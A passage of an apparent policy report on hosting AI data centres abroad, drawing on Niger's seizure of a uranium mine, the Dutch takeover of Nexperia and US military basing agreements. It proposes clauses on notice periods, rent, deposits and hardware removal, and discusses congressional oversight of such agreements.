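### Niger takes a uranium mine

Niger's dispute with the French nuclear company Orano shows how weak a tribunal's order can be and how hard it can be to profit from a seizure. Orano owned 63.4% of Somaïr, which mines uranium at Arlit in northern Niger, and a Nigerien state company owned the rest, according to World Nuclear News' *Niger reveals plans to sell Somaïr uranium*.

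Soldiers took power in Niger in July 2023. The new authorities obstructed Somaïr's exports and had taken operational control of its mine by December 2024. On 19 June 2025 they nationalised the company. They used no legal proceedings and paid nothing, according to Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025*.

Orano had already started arbitration at ICSID, calling it the company's "last possible recourse". On 23 September 2025 the tribunal ordered Niger not to sell the uranium it was withholding, transfer it to third parties or help anyone else do so, according to Orano's *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger*. The tribunal also asked Niger to release Orano's representative, detained since May.

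In late November a convoy left the mine carrying about 1,050 tons, according to a security source cited in *Orano says uranium convoy from seized Niger mine poses safety risks*. Orano said the shipment breached the tribunal's order. Niger's leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani, claimed a "legitimate right" to sell the country's resources to anyone. Whether the shipment breached the order is debatable, because the order covered sales and transfers to third parties and the convoy stopped in Niamey, Niger's capital. In either case, the tribunal had no means of stopping the trucks.

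Getting the uranium out of the country was harder. Satellite images showed 34 trucks arriving at Niamey's airport in early December, Donadieu and Arana reported for AFP in *Niger faces dilemma over uranium shipment stuck at airport*. Niger is landlocked and had closed its border with Benin, which has the nearest port. The road to Togo crosses areas where jihadist groups attack travellers. French prosecutors then opened an investigation into suspected theft, and a source told AFP that Togo would have to seize the cargo if it entered Togolese territory. A Russian ship waited off the Togolese port of Lomé for weeks and left empty, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Niger Can Seize Uranium but Cannot Sell It* (2026).

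By the end of May 2026, Niger had exported none of the uranium since the nationalisation (Hessoun 2026, *Uranium du Niger*). More than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million, were still in the country, and the mines minister acknowledged that the legal cases were blocking sales. Tiani had offered to return about 95 tonnes to France as Orano's share, but the two sides reached no agreement. In August the airport stock was still there, although a Romanian company had reportedly offered to buy a third of it (Noude 2026, *Uranium du Niger*).

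Niger meanwhile strengthened its control of the mine. In May it cancelled a concession dating from 1968, and in August it gave the mining permit to a new state company, according to World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute sees no realistic prospect of Orano getting the mine back.

Another seizure in Niger ended in a compromise. The government took the undeveloped Madaouela uranium project from GoviEx Uranium in 2024. In 2026 it handed the project back in return for a 40% stake, double its earlier share, as Diarra (2026) reports in *Niger Doubles Its Stake in a Big Uranium Project to 40%*. The Australian company Atomic Eagle now holds the rest. The new contract started the process of ending the arbitration, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement clears way for resumption of Niger uranium project*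 (2026). The investor's claim for money probably helped it recover a share of the project, because Niger still needed someone to build the mine.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that almost any state can seize property on its own territory, but selling it abroad requires ports, insurers and neighbours that the state does not control. That constraint applies only partly to AI chips. Niger has no domestic use for its uranium, but a host state can use seized chips where they are and sell the computing over the internet. Stolen model weights can also be sent over the internet. The host would depend on foreigners mainly for software, spare parts and the next generation of chips.

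### The Netherlands takes control of Nexperia

A state can take control of a company without becoming its owner. Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act because he believed Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was improperly moving its technology and money abroad.

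The Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply, while normal production continued, according to the government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* explains that the order under the Act could last at most a year.

A Dutch court went further in a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board. It suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with decisive authority and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government said it had played no part in these decisions.

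China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and carmakers around the world ran short of chips. On 19 November, 50 days after issuing the order, the minister suspended it, citing China's steps to restore supplies. A trade deal between the United States and China had also helped settle the matter. The minister had not revoked the order, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

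The court's measures outlasted the minister's. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia and kept the measures in place (CMS, *Europe's chip crisis*, 2026). In November it told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Wingtech said the ruling had no effect in China and that it would appeal. Court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a minority or majority stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026), so a temporary loss of control could still end in a change of ownership.

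Wingtech has sought compensation under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. It reportedly filed a notice of arbitration (Wolters Kluwer, *A crash foretold*) and puts the damage at more than $8 billion. Legal experts think it is unlikely to recover the full amount (Techzine, *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*). Wingtech has had faster results in China, where a court froze 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*).

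China's export restrictions influenced the Dutch government within weeks, long before a tribunal could have awarded any money. The home state of an AI chip supplier could put similar pressure on a host. But the pressure worked in Nexperia's case partly because the Netherlands and its neighbours needed the parts immediately. A host that already had working chips could wait much longer.

The Dutch order also shows how a host could leave the owner's title to the hypothetical site alone but forbid the operator to remove chips, close accounts or move customers' work abroad. An agreement that defined seizure only as a transfer of ownership would not cover such an order. The definition should also include any order that lets officials run the site or overrule the operator for more than a short, fixed period.

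### When seizure pays

A host acting purely for profit would seize the chips if their usable value exceeded the compensation it expected to pay plus the value of the supplies and support it would lose. Suppose a home-state company, instead of a local one, owns the 35,000 chips at the hypothetical site. The chips cost $40,000 each and lose value evenly over five years.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
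| Original cost of the chips | $1.4 billion |
| Value after two years | $840 million |
| Value to the host if only half are usable without foreign support | $420 million |
| Expected compensation, with a 30% chance of paying $840 million | $252 million |
| Gain before counting lost future supply | $168 million |

Future supply would have to be worth more than $168 million to the host to deter seizure. The 30% chance of compensation is lower than ICSID's 90% because an investor must also have a treaty or contract that lets it bring a claim, and then win. If the chances were 60% for having a valid claim, 60% for winning and 85% for being paid, the overall chance would be about 31%.

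The value of future supply to the host is the benefit it gets from the chips beyond their price, since it would normally have to pay for them. If that benefit is 20% of the price, the host would have to lose access to $840 million of future chips, or 21,000 at the same price, to lose $168 million. A host that planned to buy only a few thousand more would not be deterred.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

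| Change | Value of future supply needed to deter seizure |
|---|---|
| The chips are new | Over $280 million |
| The chips are four years old | Over $56 million |
| The chance of paying compensation is 50% | Any amount above zero |
| Nobody can claim compensation | Over $420 million |
| Another supplier provides support, so 90% of the chips are usable | Over $504 million |

The fourth row may be closest to the original version of the invented site, where a local company owns the chips. Local ownership can therefore make seizure cheaper for the host.

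If the host can get software and parts from another supplier, it gains more from seizing the chips and has less reason to fear losing future deliveries. A home state's promise to cut off support after a seizure is therefore a much stronger deterrent if other chip-supplying states make the same promise.

The calculation omits the building, which would add to the host's gain. It also omits the lost profits that a tribunal might award and the other investors who might leave, both of which would make seizure less attractive. Political motives are left out too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes how Niger's rulers won support by presenting the seizure as the recovery of stolen wealth, and the Dutch minister said he was protecting economic security. A government with motives like these may act even if it expects to lose money.

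### How model weights change the calculation

The host may also get the model weights, which could be worth far more to it than the chips. Suppose a usable copy is worth $1 billion to the host. If the host were certain to get it, the value of future supply needed to deter a seizure would rise from $168 million to $1.168 billion.

A 20% chance of getting the weights adds $200 million to the host's expected gain, so future supply would have to be worth over $368 million to deter a seizure. If encryption and a quick shutdown reduced the chance to 2%, the figure would be $188 million, close to the original result. Protecting the weights can therefore do more to deter a seizure than moderately improving the chance of compensation. It would reduce the host's expected gain by $180 million, while raising the chance of compensation from 30% to 40% would reduce it by $84 million.

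Compensation for stolen weights is also hard to calculate. The developer still has its own copy, so it would have to prove how much it lost because someone else had one. A host that wants only the weights may prefer to steal them secretly, which would leave its chip supply intact unless someone discovered the theft.

The home state can reduce the temptation further by spreading out deliveries. If it sent 7,000 chips a year instead of 35,000 at once, the stock would build up over five years and be worth at most $840 million. Leaving the weights aside, future supply would then need to be worth at most $168 million to deter a seizure, down from $280 million. The host would also never be more than a year from its next shipment, so it would feel the loss of supply after a seizure much sooner.

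A deposit could help where future deliveries are not valuable enough to deter seizure. If the host placed $200 million with a neutral bank and automatically lost it after a seizure, the deposit alone would exceed the $168 million gain in the original example. It would not be enough to deter a host that had a 20% chance of getting the model weights, and a host might reasonably refuse to lock up so much money unless the home state also made a deposit against its own breaches.

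## How long agreements last when governments change

A host government that would lose money by seizing a data centre may still want it gone. It can let the agreement expire, terminate it by giving notice, or declare it void. Host governments have ended agreements for American military bases in all three ways since 1945, often after a change of leadership, and political scientists have tried to identify which hosts are most likely to do so.

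### Which hosts end basing agreements

In the usual explanation, a ruler admits foreign forces in return for money, weapons or protection. When the ruler falls, the successors can win support by rejecting a deal the public associates with the old regime.

In *Embattled Garrisons*, Calder (2007) looked for testable rules about why military bases come and go. He concluded that their political prospects vary from host to host in fairly predictable ways, and that they are hard to keep without large-scale financial support. In comments published by the University of Cambridge, he said that a change of regime, or even a hint of political pluralism, puts major pressure on bases.

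Cooley, in *Base Politics* (2005), argued that an agreement with an autocrat lasts only as long as the regime, because no independent court or elected legislature holds the next ruler to it. Agreements with new democracies are also risky, since opposition leaders in Thailand, Greece and South Korea won elections after campaigning against American bases. Agreements with mature democracies are more durable because an established legal order outlasts the government that signed them. Spain's government, for example, pulled its troops out of Iraq in 2004 but still let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón in support of the war.

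Cooley's 2008 book, also called *Base Politics*, added the host's dependence on the United States as a factor. According to Hateruma's doctoral dissertation, *Conditions for U.S. Agreement on the Closure of Contested Overseas Bases*, the book argues that autocracies and new democracies are most likely to expel American forces when they do not need American protection or aid.

Turkey's refusal to admit American troops in 2003 seems to count against this theory. Cooley attributes the refusal to the weak institutions of a young democracy, but if every democracy that refuses counts as immature, no case could contradict him. Spain's refusal to support the war with Iran in 2026 is a fairer test, since Spain had been a democracy for decades. Spain restricted what the Americans could do but left the basing agreement in force. The theory therefore holds up as a claim about how long bases last, but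 not about whether the host will allow a particular operation.

### Contracts that leave gaps

Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt's *Contracting Sovereignty* (2009) looks at the contract as well as the host's politics. Spruyt sets out the theory in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* (2009), drawing on the economist Oliver Hart's work on firms.

Contracts between states are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation that might arise over several decades. Somebody therefore needs the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which economists call the residual right of control. At a military base, this right normally belongs to the host country.

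Spruyt draws several predictions from this:

- When the two states renegotiate, the holder of the residual rights will bargain hard and can win better terms even from a much stronger state.
- The arrangement is more likely to last if both sides keep gaining from it, or if the holder has no other partner to turn to.
- The holder has the most trouble making its promises believable. It can reassure the other side by giving the residual rights to a third party.

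He illustrates the danger from rival partners with Uzbekistan, which expelled American forces in 2005 after Russia had signalled that it would offer a security relationship with less interference in Uzbek affairs.

When compute is sited abroad, the host and home states divide the residual rights, which are the rights to decide what an agreement leaves open. The host decides most open questions about land, permits and electricity. The home state decides much of what is left open about the chips. For example, the American rule of November 2026 on remote access added a restriction on chips already delivered. Either state can therefore reopen the bargain. A third party, such as the shutdown panel proposed earlier, could decide some of the open questions, but neither state is likely to hand over all of them.

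### A later test

*Access Granted*, a RAND study by Pettyjohn and Kavanagh (2016), examined challenges to American bases from 1945 to 2014. They agree with Cooley that consolidated democracies, whose institutions are firmly established, are the safest hosts. But they rank authoritarian states as the least reliable, whereas they read Cooley's book as ranking democratising states last.

Their 36 examples do not settle the disagreement. Each is a period in which a country hosted American forces under one type of government and for one main motive. The counts below show how many of these periods ended with the host revoking all access.

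| Type of host | Periods listed | Ended in revocation | Years of hosting per revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated democracy | 11 | 2 | About 94 |
| Democratising | 11 | 4 | About 34 |
| Authoritarian | 14 | 6 | About 41 |

Authoritarian hosts revoked agreements in 43% of hosting periods, compared with 36% for democratising hosts, but democratising hosts had more revocations per year of hosting. One more or one fewer revocation could change either ranking, and the list is a set of examples, not a full record. Consolidated democracies, though, are much safer on both measures.

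The host's motive also affects how long access lasts. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh find that hosts interested mainly in payment are the most likely to restrict or end access. Such hosts have a reason to stress local opposition, or even stir it up, because doing so raises the price. Access is more secure when the host and the United States face a shared threat, but only for as long as the threat lasts. It is most secure where the host's political elites broadly agree that an American presence is good for their country.

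They class the UAE as an authoritarian host that shares a threat with the United States. Its data centre agreements look more like a trade of investment for chips, which is a less stable kind of relationship than one based on a shared threat. But the UAE can't easily buy equivalent chips elsewhere, so the danger Spruyt describes, of a rival partner, is fairly small for now.

### Ten expulsions and renegotiations

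The table covers complete expulsions, a suspension and a dispute that ended in higher rent.

| Host and year | Trigger | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1966 | President de Gaulle left NATO's military command | About a year | American forces left by April 1967 |
| Libya, 1970 | Military coup in September 1969 | About six months | The United States left Wheelus Air Base in June 1970, nine months after the coup |
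| Turkey, 1975 | American arms embargo after Turkey invaded Cyprus | About a month | Most American activity stopped, then resumed in 1978 after Congress lifted the embargo |
| Iran, 1979 | Revolution | None | The United States lost its listening posts within weeks |
| Philippines, 1991 | Senate rejected a new treaty | About a year | The Subic Bay naval base closed in November 1992 |
| Uzbekistan, 2005 | Quarrel over a massacre and refugees | 180 days | American forces left in under four months |
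| Kyrgyzstan, 2009 | Russia offered over $2 billion in loans and aid | 180 days | American forces stayed, and the rent rose from $17.4 million to $60 million a year |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2014 | A later government declined to renew | About a year | American forces left in June 2014 |
| Ecuador, 2009 | President Correa declined to renew a ten-year agreement | Over a year | American forces left Manta by September 2009 |
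| Niger, 2024 | Military government cancelled the agreement | None at first | The two sides agreed on a withdrawal, which took six months from the cancellation |

#### Libya and the limits of the regime-change theory

King Idris of Libya had already agreed to end American base rights before Muammar Qaddafi's coup. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh recount that President Nasser of Egypt denounced foreign bases in Arab countries in February 1964, and that within days Idris announced he would not renew the rights when they expired in 1970. The coup brought the American departure forward by only a few months. Cooley counts Libya among the autocratic allies whose fall led to the loss of an American base, but if Nasser's pressure led to the loss, the change of government explains little of it.

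#### Uzbekistan keeps to its exit clause

The United States paid $15 million for the use of the Karshi-Khanabad airfield in Uzbekistan, known as K2. In 2002 it also gave the Uzbek army $120 million in equipment and the security services $82 million. In May 2005 Uzbek forces fired on demonstrators in the city of Andijon. Human rights organisations estimated that 700 to 800 people died, while the government admitted to 180. The United States then backed a UN airlift of 439 refugees whom Uzbekistan wanted returned, and Uzbekistan ordered the Americans to leave K2.

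Cooley calls this the end of any illusion that the regime was a reliable partner. Uzbekistan still used the agreement's termination clause, which gave the Americans 180 days to close the base. The money did not secure a lasting stay, but the exit clause worked even though the two governments had fallen out badly.

#### The Philippines changes the default

The first basing agreement with the Philippines, signed in 1947, was supposed to last 99 years. In 1966 the two governments cut the remaining term to 25 years. During later talks, Manila asked for rent of $1.2 billion a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Promise and Perils of Foreign Bases*. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo damaged Clark Air Base, which made it easy for the Americans to give up the base.

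The agreement covering the US naval base at Subic Bay expired in September 1991, and keeping the base required a new treaty approved by two-thirds of the Philippine Senate. Senators rejected the treaty by 12 votes to 11, so the US presence there ended.

American forces returned under the 1998 Visiting Forces Agreement. A 2014 agreement had an initial term of ten years, after which it stays in force unless one side ends it with a year's notice. Opponents must therefore act to end it, whereas in 1991 they only had to block a renewal.

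The notice period in the 1998 agreement has proved useful. President Duterte gave 180 days' notice in February 2020, after the United States cancelled a senator's visa. He suspended the countdown three times and withdrew the notice in July 2021. If the agreement had ended immediately, the two governments would have had to negotiate a new one.

#### The search for a replacement

Host politics may explain why a government demands that a foreign base close, but not how quickly the forces leave. Hateruma studied bases in Spain, the Philippines and Okinawa, and argues that the United States agrees to close a contested base once it has secured an alternative that can meet the same threat.

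In 1988 the United States agreed to leave Torrejón, near Madrid, after Italy accepted the aircraft based there. The United States spread the work of its Philippine bases among sites it already used, including in Japan and Guam. In 1996 it agreed to return Futenma, an air station on Okinawa, but the station was still operating when Hateruma wrote because its replacement was not ready.

The argument is strongest where the host is willing to wait. Iran's revolutionaries, by contrast, did not give the Americans time to build new listening posts. For data centres, the argument suggests that an exit date will be easier to keep if the developer already has spare capacity elsewhere.

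### The bases that survived

Basing agreements are less fragile than a table of expulsions suggests. Hateruma counts 108 overseas bases that the United States closed or agreed to close between 1989 and 2018. Host countries contested only 12 of them (11%), and the Pentagon gave up most of the others for its own reasons. Her list of contested bases leaves out those in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, so the share depends partly on what counts as a base.

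Many bases also outlasted the government that had admitted them. The base in Kyrgyzstan survived the overthrow of two presidents, in 2005 and 2010. Cooley reported that its fees and business made up 5% to 10% of the country's economy, which gave the new leaders a good reason to keep it. After its military government fell in 1974, Greece repeatedly renegotiated American basing rights, adding restrictions and asking for more money. By 1989, according to Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, a candidate in Greece could win easily while promising to uphold the basing agreement.

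Bases often survived because of payment or force, so we cannot tell from the record how much an agreement's wording contributed. Governments may also write stronger clauses for hosts they trust less. Strong clauses would then be most common in the riskiest agreements, which could make them look useless in a comparison.

The apparent success rate for permission to use bases has a similar flaw. Hosts approved 90% of formal American requests for access during a crisis or war, but Pettyjohn and Kavanagh point out that officials may not ask when they expect a refusal.

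### Agreements meant to outlast politics

#### Guantánamo Bay

The United States has leased Guantánamo Bay from Cuba since 1903. Under a 1934 treaty, the lease continues until the United States abandons the base or both governments agree to change the terms, so Cuba cannot end it alone. Cuba's government has opposed the base since soon after the 1959 revolution and refuses the rent of about $4,000 a year.

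The Guantánamo Bay lease gives the United States a legal argument for staying, but American troops are the main reason it still holds the base. When Cuba cut off the water in 1964, the Americans built a desalination plant. A commercial data centre would have no troops to maintain its supplies.

#### The British bases in Cyprus

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain kept two areas covering about 3% of the island. They are British territory, so there is no lease that could expire or that Cyprus could end. Cyprus accepted this as part of the settlement that gave it independence. A state that is already independent is unlikely to give up territory for a data centre.

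Owning the land does not make the bases self-sufficient either. The large power station at Dhekelia stands on Cypriot territory surrounded by one of the British areas. A home state that owned the ground under a data centre might still depend on its neighbour for electricity.

#### Diego Garcia

Britain chose a long lease over sovereignty for Diego Garcia, its joint base with the United States. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, as rapidly as possible. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritius as sovereign over the islands. In return, Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years, with an option for 40 more. Britain estimated that this would cost an average of about £101 million a year.

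The treaty lets Mauritius end the arrangement early only on narrow grounds, such as a failure to pay. But after the two countries announced an outline deal in October 2024, and before they signed the treaty, Mauritius elected a new prime minister, who reopened the financial terms.

The United States runs most of the base but is not a party to the treaty. The Trump administration welcomed the deal in May 2025. In January 2026 the president called it an act of "great stupidity", and in February he reportedly withdrew his support after Britain hesitated over strikes on Iran. Britain had still not passed the law it needed to bring the treaty into force. The treaty's 99-year term would protect the base mainly if Mauritius changed its mind, but the immediate threat to the deal came from the United States.

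### When the home state changes course

The home state can also disrupt a working arrangement. Turkey suspended American activity in 1975 without a change of government, in retaliation for an embargo that Congress had imposed against President Ford's wishes.

Greenland is a more extreme case, in which an open-ended agreement with a friendly host did not stop the stronger party from demanding more. A 1951 agreement with Denmark lets the United States maintain defence facilities there for as long as the North Atlantic Treaty lasts, and American forces still operate Pituffik Space Base under it. Although Denmark had not tried to remove them, President Trump demanded ownership of the island, and in January 2026 he threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him. He dropped the threat after announcing the "framework" of a deal with NATO's secretary general. The United States, Denmark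 and Greenland began talks, but Denmark and Greenland refused to give up sovereignty.

A formal treaty may not bind a later American president for long either. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senators sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case. As with Uzbekistan, the exit clause still held, and Carter gave the year's notice that the treaty required.

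For compute, the home state can change its policy more easily by amending an export rule, as it did when it moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 in July 2026.

### How long a data centre needs

The exit periods above were all shorter than the time needed to build a large data centre. American forces had about a year to leave France and six months to leave Niger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new data centre takes 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany.

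Suppose the host of the hypothetical 100-megawatt site ends the agreement, and the developer starts work on a replacement in the United States the same day. The table uses the site's revenue of nearly $200 million a month.

| Notice | Months without the site | Revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days, as in Bahrain's cloud law | 20 | Nearly $4.0 billion |
| 180 days, as in Uzbekistan | 18 | Nearly $3.6 billion |
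| One year | 12 | Nearly $2.4 billion |
| 24 months, as in Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg | 0 | None, if construction runs on time |

These are upper limits, because the developer could rent computing elsewhere or the operator could move the chips into a building that already has power and cooling. Keeping the chips would preserve most of the investment. But if the replacement were in Germany, even 24 months' notice would leave a gap of 18 months.

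A hurried departure also makes oversight harder, because inspectors need to account for all 35,000 chips when a site closes, rather than the sample of 300 they can check on an ordinary visit.

### Clauses for a change of government

#### Fixed term

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) examined a random sample of international agreements and found that states use fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain. A government that dislikes an agreement with an end date can wait for it to expire instead of breaking it, as Ecuador did with its agreement on a foreign base. In November 2025, Ecuador's voters rejected, by about 60% to 40%, a proposal to lift the constitutional ban on foreign bases, so the country's refusal to host them has lasted through several changes of president.

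Six years would be a sensible first term for a data centre agreement, since the hardware will need replacing by then. Later governments would probably try to shorten a 99-year term, as happened in the Philippines. After the first term, the agreement should continue unless one side gives notice, as the newer Philippine agreement does.

A drawback of a fixed term is that nobody will want to install new chips a year before the agreement might end. The two states should therefore decide by the end of the fourth year whether to continue, before the owner orders the next generation of chips.

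#### Notice

Two years' notice would match the time needed to build a replacement in the United States, and would give a new government time to reconsider, as Duterte did. It would not stop a government that wanted the site closed immediately. Niger cancelled its agreement with immediate effect but let the Americans stay for months because they needed time to pack. A host that wants to keep the chips has no reason to allow time for their removal.

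Chip deliveries should stop on the day either side gives notice. Otherwise the host could announce its exit and use the next two years to build up its stock.

#### Review dates

Planned reviews let a new government claim to have improved the agreement without ending it. They also give the host regular chances to demand more. Spruyt's theory predicts that the host will use them, and Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found this pattern among hosts that want payment.

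The two states could limit the damage by deciding in advance what a review may change. Every three years they might renegotiate the rent, local jobs and the host's reserved share of the computing. The review could not change the rules on inspection, barred customers and shutdown. If the talks failed, the old terms would continue, so neither state could gain by letting the deadline pass.

#### Rising rent

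In 2009, Kyrgyzstan more than tripled the rent it charged the United States for the Manas air base by threatening to close it. The higher payment kept the base open for five more years. Paying more after a threat also shows other host countries that they can raise the rent by threatening closure.

Agreeing on a payment formula at the start would reduce the host's temptation to renegotiate, because it would have less reason to feel cheated by an old agreement. If the host received 3% of revenue, the hypothetical site would pay it about $72 million a year at full capacity, and more if the site became more profitable. An independent accountant would need to check the revenue, because the operator could reduce the payment by charging a related company too little for computing.

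Rent will not satisfy a government that objects to the site on principle. It can also lose its political value if the public thinks officials are stealing it. Publishing the payments would help with this, especially in a country where the next government might come to power by attacking its predecessor's corruption.

#### Removing the hardware

American forces in Niger could take their portable equipment but had to leave a base at Agadez that had cost about $110 million to build. A data centre's operator would be in a better position, because most of the value is in equipment that can be moved. But at the invented site, a local company owns the chips, so the home state would need an option to buy them at a price set in advance.

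The price would fall during the notice period. Under the assumptions used earlier for seizure, the chips would be worth $840 million after two years and $280 million after four. If notice came at the end of the second year, waiting out the notice period would save up to $560 million. But the chips could still do dangerous work in the meantime, so waiting makes sense only if oversight continues.

#### Winding down under oversight

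Oversight is most likely to lapse after a government gives notice that it is ending the agreement and before the equipment leaves. During that period, the home state has stopped deliveries, so the host has no future ones to lose. The main controls should stay in force until the equipment has gone, as in the US nuclear agreement with the UAE. A compute agreement should also set a timetable for removing the equipment.

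| Time after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| First week | Deliveries stop, and inspectors begin a full count of the chips |
| First three months | The developer stops training and removes any model weights that it does not need for current users |
| Months 4 to 12 | Customers move their data and work elsewhere while the site keeps running |
| Months 13 to 24 | The operator removes nine or ten racks a week, and inspectors record every serial number |
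| End of month 24 | Inspectors confirm that the site is empty, and a neutral bank releases both states' deposits |

The racks that serve hospitals and other protected services should be removed last. If the host wants to keep these racks, the two states could agree to leave a small number of older chips in place and continue to inspect them.

The deposits replace the influence each side loses during the wind-down. The host would forfeit its deposit if it blocked inspectors or the removal of racks. The home state would forfeit its deposit if it withheld spare parts and software updates before the two years were up, or ordered the operator to leave early without a serious breach by the host. Congress could also write the two-year supply promise into law, so a new president could not cancel it by amending an export rule.

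A deposit gives the least protection against a revolutionary government. The people who seized the American listening posts in Iran would not have cared about money the Shah had placed in a foreign bank. In countries where a sudden collapse is plausible, it is safer to keep fewer chips on site and no model weights that the developer could not accept losing.

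## Who can hold the parties to account

With the clauses proposed so far, two governments could bar customers, stop jobs and order the hardware out of a data centre. They could also agree privately to ignore a breach, or use the site for surveillance that neither public knows about. They are accountable for how they use this control only if someone else can demand an explanation and penalise them if it is inadequate.

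| Party at the invented site | Who can demand an explanation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Home-state government | Its legislature, courts and voters | They may not know what it has agreed |
| Host-state government | Its legislature, courts and voters, if they are independent of it | In the Gulf, rulers face few such checks |
| Operator | Home-state regulators, host-state licensing officials, customers | They mostly see what the operator reports |
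| AI developer | Regulators where it is based or sells its models | They have no right to enter a foreign site |

Luxembourg's parliament voted on the treaty that protects Estonia's servers, and Turkey's parliament kept out an American army division. The legislatures of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no comparable power. The UAE's Federal National Council can advise on laws but cannot block them, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members. The Saudi king appoints every member of the Shura Council. Much of the public scrutiny of the Gulf deals therefore has to come from the United States.

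### Who sees the text, who votes and who can sue

American law provides very different levels of scrutiny for a treaty, an executive agreement and a non-binding memorandum.

| | Ratified treaty | Executive agreement | Non-binding memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the text | The Senate before it votes, and normally the public | Congress within about two months of signature; the public later, with exceptions | The same, but only if the memorandum is important enough to qualify |
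| Who votes in Congress | Two-thirds of the senators present must agree | Often nobody, although an earlier statute may authorise it | Nobody |
| Who can sue over a breach | The other state, if both have accepted a court or tribunal | The same | Nobody |

U.S. presidents rarely use treaties to make international agreements. Between 1939 and 1989, the United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements (Bradley 2024, *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*). Non-binding texts have since become common too, making up 88 of the 311 texts the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025 (Hollis 2026, *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*). Governments can conclude non-binding texts quickly and can usually withdraw from them immediately.

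### The Case-Zablocki Act

Congress sees these texts partly because of military bases. A Senate subcommittee created in 1969 found base and military aid agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. In 1972 Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the Secretary of State to send Congress every binding agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect.

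In 2022, Congress extended the Act to some non-binding texts. The current rules, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), require the State Department to send the texts that officials finalised the previous month, with the legal authority for each, to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees every month. The department must also publish most of them on its website, generally within 120 days after they take effect.

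A non-binding text qualifies in either of two ways:

- It could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy.
- The chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it.

The Act exempts non-binding texts that rest on the authority of the Pentagon, the armed forces or an intelligence agency, so officials could keep a memorandum on military use of a data centre outside the Act's requirements. Officials must write down binding oral agreements, but the Act does not clearly require the same for non-binding ones. The State Department need not publish classified texts, although it must still send Congress those that the Act covers.

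Export licences and company contracts fall outside the Act, so it doesn't cover Microsoft's agreement with G42. American export law keeps licence information confidential but lets the chairs and ranking members of the responsible committees see it on request. Since BIS exempted G42 from needing licences in July 2026, those members have had no new G42 licence files to request.

#### How well the Act works

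The State Department often misses its deadlines for reporting agreements to Congress and publishing them. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the department had reported 90 of the 311 texts late. One agreement reached Congress about five months after officials concluded it. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time, and it spreads the texts and their legal justifications over four web pages, with no way to search them together.

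The State Department stopped posting agreements in July 2025, during large staff cuts, and resumed only sporadically, according to *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026). Anderson is an editor at Lawfare, a national security publication that sued the department in March 2026, so this is one side's account. CREW, the ethics watchdog that represents Lawfare, says the missing texts include May 2025 agreements with Saudi Arabia and Qatar on defence sales and investment.

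On 31 August 2026 a federal judge let most of *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (Law.co, 2026) go ahead. He accepted that a media organisation suffers a real injury if officials withhold information that the law makes public. He has not yet decided whether the department broke the law. If Lawfare wins, journalists will have a way to force the release of the text of a compute agreement, but not to enforce its terms.

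Publication also gives Congress no vote. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that "transparency is not the same as consent". Congress has kept more power over nuclear cooperation. The president must submit a proposed agreement, which takes effect only after 90 days of continuous session, during which Congress can pass a resolution to block it. Because of this process, anyone can read the detailed terms of the 2009 nuclear agreement with the UAE. Congress could require the same process for large compute agreements. Since a 100-megawatt site takes about 22 months to build in the UAE, the review could finish before the chips arrived.

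### Whether the Gulf texts are public

The American AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not appear to be public in full. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce published a short statement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, which refers to "a set of joint commitments". The State Department and the Saudi foreign ministry signed a separate framework on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership*.

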